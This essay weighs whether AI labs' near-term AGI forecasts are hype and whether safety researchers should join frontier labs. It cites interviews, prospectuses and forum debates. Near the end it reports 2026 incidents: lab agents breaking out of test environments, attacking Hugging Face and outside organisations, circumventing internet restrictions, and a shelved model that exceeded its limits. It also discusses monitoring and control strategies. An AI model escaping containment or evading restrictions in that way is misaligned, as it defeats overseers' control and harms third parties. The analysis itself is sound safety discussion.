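A company that says powerful AI is near benefits whether or not the claim is true, because the claim appeals to four audiences. Investors hear that the market could be enormous. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, put the world's wages at about $50 trillion a year in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026. Customers hear that rivals who adopt the technology first may beat them. Governments hear that the company matters to national security, and safety researchers hear that the world needs their work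 now.

Warnings of catastrophe can also serve as commercial hype, since a machine that could end civilisation must be very capable. Hedging the claims also protects the speaker from being proved wrong.

Michael Hiltzik makes part of this case in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a column on the company's preliminary prospectus, the document a firm publishes before it sells shares to the public. He counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose", by which Anthropic means developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, but the company also told investors that it could not assure them of achieving it. Hiltzik thought investors were taking a lot on faith, including that revenue would outrun the cost of computing and that the founders, who control the company, would always do the right thing. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, does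 not see "a chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its financial projections, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus.

Neither Hiltzik's complaint nor Marcus's is directly about the date of AGI, and a motive to make a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance before listening to any company. If a company would be equally likely to predict it whether or not AGI was near, the prediction is not evidence and the reader's estimate should stay at 20%. If the company would make the prediction 90% of the time when AGI was near and 60% of the time when it was not, the estimate should rise to about 27%. The charge of hype is therefore a reason to give the companies' forecasts little weight, but not a reason to go below 20%, unless companies are less likely to predict AGI when it really is close.

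### What officials and investors heard

The first step of the charge holds for Anthropic, which did use one forecast on two audiences. Its March 2025 submission to the White House and Amodei's essay on interpretability, a month later, gave nearly the same dates in nearly the same words. The similar wording is slight evidence against deliberate exaggeration, because the two versions would probably differ more if the company had tailored its dates to each audience. But the firmest sentence, that the technology "will be built" by January 2029, was in the submission to the government, which had the most power to help the company.

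Anthropic's statements to investors were vaguer. Patel noted that the company had told them it planned to be profitable from 2028, but this was not a forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. Amodei also gave no year in two remarks around the time of the IPO. In the video that Anthropic showed to prospective shareholders, he said that "if we do this right" people could create "an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). On 19 November, the day the shares began trading, he called machine intelligence "one of the seminal moments in human history", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

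Anthropic filed the prospectus with the US securities regulator on 26 October. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for the rocket company SpaceX. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, put extinction in the headline next to two other listed risks, the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation.

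The part of the prospectus closest to the recruiting essays concerns AI that builds its successors. On thezvi's reading, building such AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic also listed it as a risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and reports that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them. Amodei wrote in his January essay that AI might be able to build the next generation by itself within one to two years. The passages that CBS News describes cover the same process but give no date. They present the shortage of time as a business risk, whereas a potential recruit would see it as a reason to apply.

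Thezvi thought that Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company in its prospectus and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". If he is right, this counts against the simplest version of the charge, that warnings of doom help sell shares, because Anthropic would then have had good reason to play the danger up. But the prospectus is weak evidence about what Amodei believes, in either direction. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements in it, so lawyers have good reason to include every conceivable danger and to leave out a date that may prove wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

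It is better evidence of why Anthropic would want recruits to believe him. The Associated Press lists a failure to keep key staff among the more mundane risks. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and thezvi quotes its figure of more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the previous year. That average is a poor measure of how much a safety researcher earns the company. Still, a firm with so much revenue per employee loses a lot when good people stay away, and attracting them with a sense of historic urgency is cheaper than raising pay.

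The comparison is harder for the other two laboratories. OpenAI filed its IPO papers confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and did not plan to list its shares until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Until it publishes a prospectus, outsiders cannot compare its forecast of superintelligence "this decade" with a formal statement to shareholders. The charge of hype fits Google DeepMind's safety team least well. Its hiring posts give no year, and Shah's public estimate was about a decade, which is later than someone trying to recruit with a frightening date would have picked.

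### Four explanations for the same claim

A company that gains from a forecast may still have reached it honestly. Its leaders may be exaggerating on purpose, or they may believe the forecast, either because it suits them or because the evidence supports it. The company may also have hired people who already believed it, in which case nobody inside needs to exaggerate. More than one of these explanations can be true, and different ones can apply to different people, but they would produce different evidence.

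| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Deliberate exaggeration | Internal budgets and forecasts that assume later dates than the public statements |
| Sincere but self-serving belief | Matching internal and public dates, lenient scoring of past predictions, and earlier dates from people who own more shares |
| Sincere and well-founded belief | Short-term predictions that come true as often as the speaker expected, and agreement from informed outsiders with nothing to gain |
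| Staff hired for the belief | New employees who arrive with the company's dates and barely change them after seeing unreleased models |

Nobody outside the companies has their internal budgets, but the interview with Patel offers some clues about what Amodei believes. He gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. These estimates are much more informative than "could". He then recalled saying in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", but the essay had given 2026 only as the earliest possibility. He seems to have remembered his forecast as bolder than it was, which would be surprising if he privately thought the published version too bold. However, the interview was also public, so it doesn't show what he says in meetings.

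Another exchange looks more like self-serving belief. Amodei said that eight or nine months earlier he had predicted that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months, and that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. The prediction, as he retold it, was not limited to some places. But he also volunteered that lines of code were a very weak measure, and that people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He said coding models sped up the work by perhaps 15–20% overall, a smaller figure than a salesman would have chosen.

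Patel was not sure that Anthropic's staff could judge even how much AI tools helped them. Research had found that people can feel more productive with these tools than their output justifies, and he saw no flood of new software. Amodei answered that commercial pressure left Anthropic no time to fool itself, and that the results showed in its models every few months. Patel replied that the leading companies kept swapping places, which is strange if the best coding model gives its owner a large advantage. Amodei thought the advantage had only just become big enough to matter. If he is right, the company with the best coding tools should extend its lead over the next year or two, which outsiders can check.

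Insiders' share sales will provide a further test. Existing holders supplied only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares on offer (Anthropic, 2026), but most of them must wait up to 180 days to sell more, and the co-founders up to 365 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Someone who privately expected the forecasts to fail would want to sell before others noticed. People also sell to buy houses, spread their risk or give to charity, so a modest sale would mean little, but those reasons would not easily explain a rush of sales in late 2027.

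### Does Anthropic spend as if it believed the date?

Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if a "country of geniuses" was one to three years away. Such a system could do work worth trillions of dollars, so a company that expected it should want the largest data centres it could get.

Amodei's answer rests on the need to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year. But if it did so and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. By his account, it would also go bankrupt if growth were fivefold, or if genius-level AI arrived in mid-2028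 instead of mid-2027. Even if the technology came on time, he thought revenue might lag by one or two years, and conceivably by five, because customers need time to adopt it.

The logic is sound but limited. Let *p* be the chance that the revenue arrives in time to pay the bill, *G* the extra gain from a huge order if it does, and *L* the loss if it doesn't. The order is worthwhile only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, so *p* must exceed *L* / (*G* + *L*). If losing the company would be three times as bad as the extra profit would be good, *p* has to be above 75%. Amodei gave the technology about a 50% chance of arriving within one to three years. If he also gave the revenue a 50% chance of following quickly, *p* would be 25%, far too low. But a sceptic who put *p* at 2% would refuse the order too. Anthropic's restraint therefore shows that its leaders aren't nearly certain of an early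 date, which Amodei had already said, but it doesn't show whether they sincerely believe the 50% estimate or privately put the chance at something like 5%.

Patel didn't accept that customers would be the bottleneck. If drug companies or banks were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies, or Anthropic could put them to work on AI research. He said Amodei's caution made sense mainly in a world where AI was ten years from earning trillions. Amodei replied that he didn't hold that view and found it hard to see how revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030, a forecast much easier to check than those in his essays.

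Patel's objection has some force against the definition of powerful AI. A system that can work alone for weeks and outthink Nobel laureates should be able to find profitable work. If Amodei thinks revenue could lag by several years, he must expect more friction, or a less independent system, than "country of geniuses" suggests. But such a delay matters less for safety than for sales, because a model with bad goals could do harm from inside the company that built it before any customer has signed a contract. Amodei can consistently hurry safety researchers and hold back on data centres, because the research has to be ready when the technology arrives, while spending on data centres has to match revenue.

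Anthropic has since made commitments of close to $800 billion over the coming decade, according to the Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). The amended prospectus of 2 November gives about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. The commitments include up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported. Over ten years, $895.4 billion is roughly $90 billion a year, about a tenth of the $1 trillion a year that Amodei had said he could not risk.

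The payments due within twelve months come to $69.8 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that pace, which would not cover these payments, let alone salaries. The company is counting on growth, but it also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to get through a year without any. Anthropic gave investors the same reason for caution that Amodei had given Patel, which suggests he was sincere on the podcast. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported the company's warning that its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash.

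These sums would make sense for a company that expected powerful AI in 2028, or for one that merely expected its coding tools to keep selling, but not for one that secretly expected AI to stall. Spending more would not have proved greater sincerity. A company could have passed Patel's test without working out the risks, and Amodei suspected that some competitors had ordered data centres that way, because it sounded cool.

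The interview may be more useful to applicants as an example of how to treat an uncertain date. Amodei ordered a great deal of compute on a 50/50 hunch, but kept enough in reserve to be wrong by a year or two. Applicants have less to lose, since a safety researcher who joins for a 2027 date that then slips still has a well-paid job, though leaving a permanent academic post or moving a family abroad is hard to reverse. His odds are also a better guide than the phrase "as soon as". If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, a median of three years gives a 90% chance within ten years, which matches Amodei's own figure, and a 50% chance during a three-year doctorate. The doctorate would then have to double the value of each later year of work to justify the delay.

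### Warnings that cost money

Shah answers the suspicion that laboratories take up safety to keep regulators away and attract idealistic staff by pointing to DeepMind's history. Its founders were already interested in AGI safety in 2010, when only a couple of small organisations worked on it and nobody had yet coined the term "effective altruism". Being visibly associated with the subject was clearly bad for a start-up's prospects at the time. DeepMind has also had an AGI safety team since 2016, and Shah was unsure whether Open Philanthropy, the field's best-known funder (now Coefficient Giving), had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had on that team.

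This is good evidence that the founders' concern was real, and it refutes the claim that the industry invented the risk to sell chatbots. It is weaker evidence about Google, which bought DeepMind four years later and has far more people in charge, not all of whom take AGI safety seriously, as Shah concedes. It is also almost no evidence about when AGI will come, since a founder can care sincerely about AGI for fifteen years and still be wrong, or too hopeful, about the date.

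Anthropic's best example of a costly stand has the same limitation. Early in 2026 it broke with the US Defense Department over the possible use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *Help wanted*, an Axios article about the company's recruitment. Anthropic said a move by the Trump administration could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue (Fortune, 2026). A firm that would say anything for money would have avoided this dispute. But the dispute was about how people may use AI now, and Anthropic could have taken the same position even if it expected powerful AI only in 2045.

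Axios also wrote that Anthropic was "putting money behind its belief" in the dangers, because it had 32 openings for people to stop misuse, such as attempts to make explosives or nuclear weapons. The jobs paid in the mid to upper $200,000s. At $275,000 each, the 32 salaries come to about $9 million a year, which Anthropic earned in a little over an hour in the third quarter. It already employed hundreds of people on safety, so its whole safety budget is much larger, but the advertisements alone are weak evidence of its belief.

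Amodei's call for a slower pace in September is harder to dismiss as hype. According to the Associated Press, he also warned that month that AI might be able to command a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet in six to twelve months. He gave this warning weeks before Anthropic, which makes such agents, offered its shares for sale. Slower progress could also delay revenue that Anthropic needs for bills it cannot cancel. However, thezvi notes that Anthropic committed only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. A slowdown that applied to everyone would leave its lead intact. Investors were not put off, and the shares sold at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The warning therefore either hurt the sale less than one might expect or attracted buyers who found it impressive.

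The people who run Anthropic had unusual freedom to accept such costs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that US law requires the company, as a public benefit corporation, to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose, and that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. They can't blame impatient shareholders if they put growth first, so their choices from now on will be better evidence of their beliefs than most chief executives' choices would be. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News he thought the company was asking investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might fall behind.

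### Why agreement inside a laboratory proves little

Applicants often hear that the people closest to the technology expect AGI soon. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to apply, and some teams, such as Google DeepMind's, openly look for them.

Suppose that 20% of qualified researchers expect AGI within five years, and that they are eight times as likely as the others to apply to a laboratory and be hired. The ratio of believers to others on staff would then be 20 × 8 to 80 × 1, or two to one. Because this would be true even if AGI were a century away, a survey finding that two-thirds of the staff expect AGI within five years could reflect how the laboratory hires rather than how close AGI is.

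Employees' opinions are also not independent. Colleagues see the same demonstrations and talk to each other, and most own shares that are worth more if people believe the forecast. A thousand employees who watched the same model fix the same bug have one piece of evidence between them. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours reports that many lab staff agree with the odds Anthropic's Jack Clark gives for automated AI research, but the number who agree should add little to Clark's reasons.

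Critics are also selected for their views. People who think AGI is near are unlikely to build careers on calling it hype, and sceptical columnists have an incentive to write what their readers expect. Agreement among critics should therefore be discounted as much as agreement among the labs' engineers.

Disagreement and changes of mind are more informative, because the hiring process doesn't select for them. Shah's estimate of a decade counts for more because he leads a team that selects for belief in near AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo kept his early dates after leaving OpenAI and losing faith in its leaders, so he probably didn't hold them to please his employer, though he may well have held them before he joined. The most useful cases would be people who arrived as sceptics and changed their minds because of something they saw, or who arrived as believers and moved their dates back. An applicant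 can ask interviewers when they expected AGI before joining, when they expect it now, and which result changed their estimate.

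## Does a near date argue for joining a laboratory or for staying out?

A nearer date for AGI strengthens some steps of the urgency argument and weakens others. If AGI is two years away, delay matters more, but a new employee also has less time to be useful. Someone who needs six months to learn how a laboratory works would have 18 productive months left if AGI came in two years, and 114 if it came in ten. If the job also brings AGI closer, it shortens the already limited time that everyone else working on safety has left.

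A near date can be a reason to join a laboratory or to stay out. Shortly before AGI, it helps to work where the newest models are and where managers decide which protections to use. But governments take years to pass laws and negotiate treaties, so someone who thinks only these can prevent a disaster has a reason to start working on them at once, outside the companies.

Many people on both sides agree about the danger. Those who advise engineers never to work at a frontier laboratory think that AI smarter than humans could wipe out humanity unless somebody solves alignment first. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at the funder Open Philanthropy since 2019, puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, but he joined Anthropic in November 2025.

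### Do safety researchers bring AGI closer?

One objection to joining is that a laboratory mainly produces more powerful AI, and safety research helps to make and sell it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helped developers control their models, but it also turned chatbots into products people would pay for. Critics expect the same of other safety work. Scalable oversight eventually needs AI systems about as capable as the researchers they assist, so a team working on it has a reason to want such systems. Tests for dangerous abilities also give engineers scores they can try to raise.

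80,000 Hours accepts that feedback training arguably sped up the field, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance. It thinks training larger models on more data probably does most to bring AGI closer, while adjusting a finished model or building applications does less. Some safety jobs might even slow progress toward AGI.

80,000 Hours also gives two reasons why acceleration might not always be harmful. If developers hold back while chips pile up, a later project could use them all at once, making progress faster and more dangerous. And a responsible company that moves quickly might reduce the harm that careless ones do. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because companies buy many of those chips expecting models to keep improving, so a slowdown would probably reduce purchases too. The second is persuasive only to someone who already thinks one company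 is unusually responsible.

By a rough calculation, a safety researcher who brings AGI forward even slightly could do more harm than good. Suppose that 1,000 people worldwide work on safety, and that AGI is two years away. The recruit adds 18 months of work. If the recruit also brings AGI forward by *d* months, the others lose about 1,000 × *d* months of work in total, so the recruit does more harm than good if *d* exceeds 0.018 months, or 13 hours. With AGI ten years away, the limit is about three and a half days. A single discovery that speeds up the whole field is therefore much harder to justify when AGI is near.

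But most people probably contribute to acceleration a little at a time. A researcher who works for 114 months then causes more acceleration than one who works for 18, but also does proportionally more safety work, so the date doesn't affect whether joining is worthwhile. On either date, it is worthwhile if each month of work brings AGI forward by less than a thousandth of a month, about 45 minutes. Nobody has measured whether a typical alignment researcher stays under this limit. A researcher who tries to get a model to reveal its hidden goals probably does, while one who makes training more reliable may not, even if both are on the safety team.

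The calculation also gives every month the same value, which is probably wrong. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview from July 2025, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, said that a delay ten years earlier would have given the field time it had little idea how to use, whereas now he would like AI to slow down. If he is right, losing a month does more harm the closer AGI is, so a nearer date strengthens the acceleration objection.

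Karnofsky still disagreed that safety-minded people should leave. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down" if everyone in the world who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slower pace but thought the loss of careful people would outweigh it. His estimate covers people who build models as well as safety staff, so it doesn't show how much either group alone speeds up AI development.

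Karnofsky also denied that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would prefer to slow down together but each gains by speeding up. He thought that too many leaders did not believe in the risks or did not mind them, and that these leaders would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew and would find recruiting easier. He said he would have "egg on my face" if most of them turned out to be secretly worried, and that he would be surprised if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China were.

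A year later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the very comparison Karnofsky had rejected. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi noted that SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI, was conspicuously missing. Karnofsky seems to have underestimated how many people at rival companies wanted a way to slow down together. But he may still be right about the companies that matter most to his argument, the ones that would carry on regardless.

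### Working without an adequate plan

Critics also argue that no laboratory has a workable way to align AI smarter than people, so safety staff lend respectability to companies that will build it regardless. These critics judge a company mainly by whether it could notice that its safety work was failing, and stop building. They think every major laboratory would fail this test.

Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, grants most of this. He believes that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could find, and this made him more pessimistic. The plan amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. Luck would mean that people could control superintelligence without first making rapid scientific advances. Otherwise, people would have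 to rely on AI systems they barely understand, whose work would be increasingly hard to check and which might be working against them. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not yet allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence.

He joined partly because he thinks AI companies can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as studying alarming behavior in the newest models and supporting the right regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He feels worse when he imagines the field without Anthropic, though he admits that a fair comparison would include what its staff might be doing instead. He also thinks a particular job can do good even if the employer does harm overall, because employees usually strengthen whatever the company is already doing, but some jobs counteract it.

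His job was to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He gives some weight to the objection that most of the danger comes from models that disobey such a document, not from models that follow a flawed one. His case for taking this job is therefore weaker than his case for joining a laboratory at all, and he says that if he left, it would most likely be for better work elsewhere.

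One commenter thought the essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty to restrain the companies. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the same arguments differently. The lack of a plan doesn't settle whether to join a laboratory, because somebody has to look for one. Carlsmith points out that the purpose of a slowdown would be to allow time for safety research, and he does not want to rely on a pause so long that nobody needs the research.

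The weaker part of his case is how much it depends on what Anthropic does under pressure. He distrusts stories in which Anthropic does the right thing at great cost to its business. He also thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A near date makes this worse, because if powerful AI is two years away, Anthropic may have to decide soon, while it owes hundreds of billions of dollars for compute.

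Karnofsky was more hopeful, giving humanity roughly a 50% chance of a good outcome even if it stays reckless. In his scenario, the first AI systems at about human level do not all aim to take power, and people use them for safety research before superintelligence arrives. A few months could yield "millions of person-years" of work; ten million copies working for three months, for instance, would do 2.5 million person-years. This would make a near date less frightening, since most of the safety work would happen at the end. But people would need to know which results to trust, and whoever checks them probably has to be inside the company already.

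### Can outsiders do the work as well?

Some safety-minded people want to join a laboratory so that they can warn the public if something goes wrong. Critics doubt that this would work, because companies tend to restrict the most important information to senior staff, an employee can usually give such a warning only once, and evidence that convinces an insider may not convince a politician. The plan looks especially weak if AGI is near, because someone hired this year is unlikely to have the necessary access in time.

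Working for a company may also make it harder to speak freely. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would get approval for anything he published about his work there, but could otherwise write as he liked if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He accepted that colleagues, shares and lack of time might still influence what he wrote. He had published his main views on AI before joining, so others can more easily notice if his views change, a safeguard that a recent graduate would not have.

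The best reply is Shah's point that only employees can build safety measures into a model such as Gemini. He told Wiblin that Google can make only a few such changes at once, because each takes a long time to get right. He advises safety researchers to think of the companies as apathetic rather than hostile. Their staff care but are busy, so whoever proposes a change has to specify exactly what to do and show that it won't harm anything else. Google can update filters outside the model more quickly, but these don't solve every problem. If AGI is close, the company has time for only a few changes, and much depends on whether somebody inside gets the right ones adopted.

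Karnofsky's case for a company at the frontier includes the race to the top that Amodei describes. He adds that Anthropic can develop cheap safety measures that other companies are willing to adopt, and can tell the world how its models behave even if no competitor does the same. His example of a cheap measure is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for making it much harder to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. This strategy works better if AGI arrives later, because competitors need time to copy what works.

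Karnofsky did not think everyone concerned about AI safety should work at Anthropic. He said that much of what a non-profit has to offer is neutrality, and that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, because he is married to Anthropic's president. Most applicants have no such tie, so they would give up more independence than he did by joining.

Critics would rather capable people worked on policy, on ways to enforce limits on AI, or at independent research organisations. Carlsmith replies that companies can also help to restrain AI, for example by publishing credible evidence of danger. Both routes seem useful, but they suit different people. Someone who can write software to monitor a company's own AI agents probably needs to work there, whereas an expert on treaties does not need access to unreleased models.

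### How much can one more person do?

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) of Redwood Research gave a case for joining even a careless company. He imagined a developer in a great hurry that pays lip service to AI risk and employs ten people who take misalignment seriously. He thought companies were likely to show this little concern if AGI came soon. The ten would collect evidence of danger, put safeguards in place and try to produce a model they could trust with further work. They would have little influence, so keeping them would have to be easier for the company than dismissing them, and their safeguards would need to be cheap and cause almost no trouble for anyone else. Shlegeris thought ten thoughtful people could still cut the risk substantially.

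A commenter, apparently Shah (a reply calls him Rohin, and he mentions his experience at Google), objected that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without making someone else's work harder. He conceded that checking the company's internal use of AI after the fact would cause only a little disruption. Estimates of the ten's share of compute also differed. Shlegeris imagined them having 3% of the company's total. A defender of the essay reasoned that ten people out of about 1,000 researchers would normally get about 1%, and could get more because some of their projects would be useful to the company. The first commenter estimated about 0.3%, because a company spends less on work it values less, though he thought even that would be enough for useful research. Another commenter noted that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised Superalignment.

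The answer also depends on who the ten are. The same critic doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much, and a defender agreed that some would need unusual drive and political skill. Other commenters expected the company to keep the ten away from the riskiest projects or to stop hiring people like them. The company might also leave the important work to a small trusted group as AI took over more of the research. A qualified applicant who can't persuade reluctant colleagues should therefore expect to have less effect than the essay suggests.

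Shlegeris also expected worried people outside the company to greatly outnumber those inside, and wanted them to prepare techniques that require few resources for the ten to use. The scenario gives one person a reason to join and another a reason to stay at an independent organisation. An outsider who develops a good monitoring method can help ten people at each of several companies, if someone inside each company is willing to install it.

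One commenter thought that these arguments did not apply to Anthropic, because many people there would already try to implement reasonable safeguards, so one more would add much less. If so, the urgency argument for joining is weaker at Anthropic, even though its chief executive has given the most prominent early dates. An applicant moved by those dates might do more to get safeguards adopted at another company, though Anthropic could still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

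Carlsmith raised the related concern that too many safety-minded people already work at Anthropic. Their views may converge, and a mistake by one company would then affect a large part of the field. He thought working on Claude's character at Anthropic was a better opportunity for him than he had elsewhere, and accepted that he was adding to the problem.

### Have insiders changed what the companies do?

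The companies' safety policies, beginning with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, are the oldest evidence of influence from inside. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that much of his work in his first six months at Anthropic had gone into the policy, including what its next version might look like. He also worked out which dangers the company should prepare for, and hoped to add a plan to prevent people from using AI to seize power.

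Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new rule fits Karnofsky's view that a company achieves little by slowing down alone, but his interview, given seven months earlier, doesn't show whether he argued for the change. Insiders can loosen a policy as well as tighten it, and staff who joined partly because of the pledge could no longer rely on it.

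Shah's general objection to company commitments offers some defence of the rewrite. He told Wiblin that researchers once favored training models on a great deal of writing about alignment, so that the models could help with the research. Many now want to remove it, partly because a model could learn from it how to evade safeguards. A company that had promised to include it would now have to do the wrong thing or break its word. But this is a reason not to promise particular methods. Anthropic's pledge to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards left it free to change its mind about which safeguards were adequate, so the pledge was much less likely to go out of date.

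The letter of July 2026 is the clearest evidence of what employees want. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list, which shows 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. thezvi reports that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. These percentages rely on employee numbers from LinkedIn and cover all staff, not just researchers. The signers included Jan Leike and Anca Dragan, the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A Google DeepMind safety researcher who signed as Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

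The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, rather than to slow it now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signers he had talked to did not want a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean problems such as hacking, when many signers meant human extinction. Thezvi thought the wording had to be vague to get so many signatures.

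The letter is weaker evidence that employees pushed reluctant managers to act. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Amodei publicly called for a slower pace less than seven weeks later, but he had signed the letter himself, so his signature and his call probably both reflected a view he already held. Safety staff may have helped persuade him in private, but that is an inference.

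Security breaches by the companies' own models were the more obvious cause of the training pauses of 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which contained the intrusion on its own days before OpenAI linked it to the testing. Axios reported that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September it paused more training after another agent got around its internet restrictions. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, wrote in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

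Safety staff presumably investigated these incidents and helped to decide when training could resume. But the public accounts link the pauses to the incidents, and don't show that staff persuaded managers to do anything they would otherwise have refused. OpenAI's safety policy may have mattered too. Outside experts told Fortune that the attack may have crossed the threshold at which the company had promised to stop development until it had better controls, though OpenAI had not confirmed this in July.

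Governments also caused some of the year's delays. Nolan reports that Anthropic withdrew two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its models after US officials became concerned about its abilities. Someone who saw only that a model had arrived late could easily have credited the delay to the company's safety team.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that safety work inside a laboratory can stop a product. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it, and the company dropped the release planned for October. Somebody at OpenAI had to design and run the safety tests, and without the results the company would have had less reason to hold the model back. We can only infer whether safety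 staff recommended shelving it or had to overcome opposition.

Shah described a similar but more routine practice at Google. Before each launch, staff test whether a model would help someone write a suicide note or incite violence, and Google does not release the model if the results are bad enough. A new employee could contribute to such tests within months, and the work does not require the seniority needed to change a company's strategy, so this kind of job loses less of its value if AGI is near.

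## How the 2026 and 2027 dates look in December 2026

Amodei named 2026 as the earliest year for powerful AI, and the year is almost over. On 30 November he wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor without people, though it may be able to in the near future, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's mocking account of his essay. He does not seem to think powerful AI has arrived, since a system that outdid Nobel laureates in most fields, including programming, could presumably build its successor. His other date, 2027, could still prove correct.

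### Amodei's definition, clause by clause

Under Amodei's definition, powerful AI differs from the models companies already have mainly because it must be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, work alone for up to weeks, run in millions of copies, and think at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Today's models partly meet the clause on expertise. Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, that AI recently helped settle a mathematical problem that had gone unsolved for 87 years. Models do much worse when success is a matter of judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested this for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff thought none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's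 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which is easiest when a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, which is a large part of what makes a laureate exceptional.

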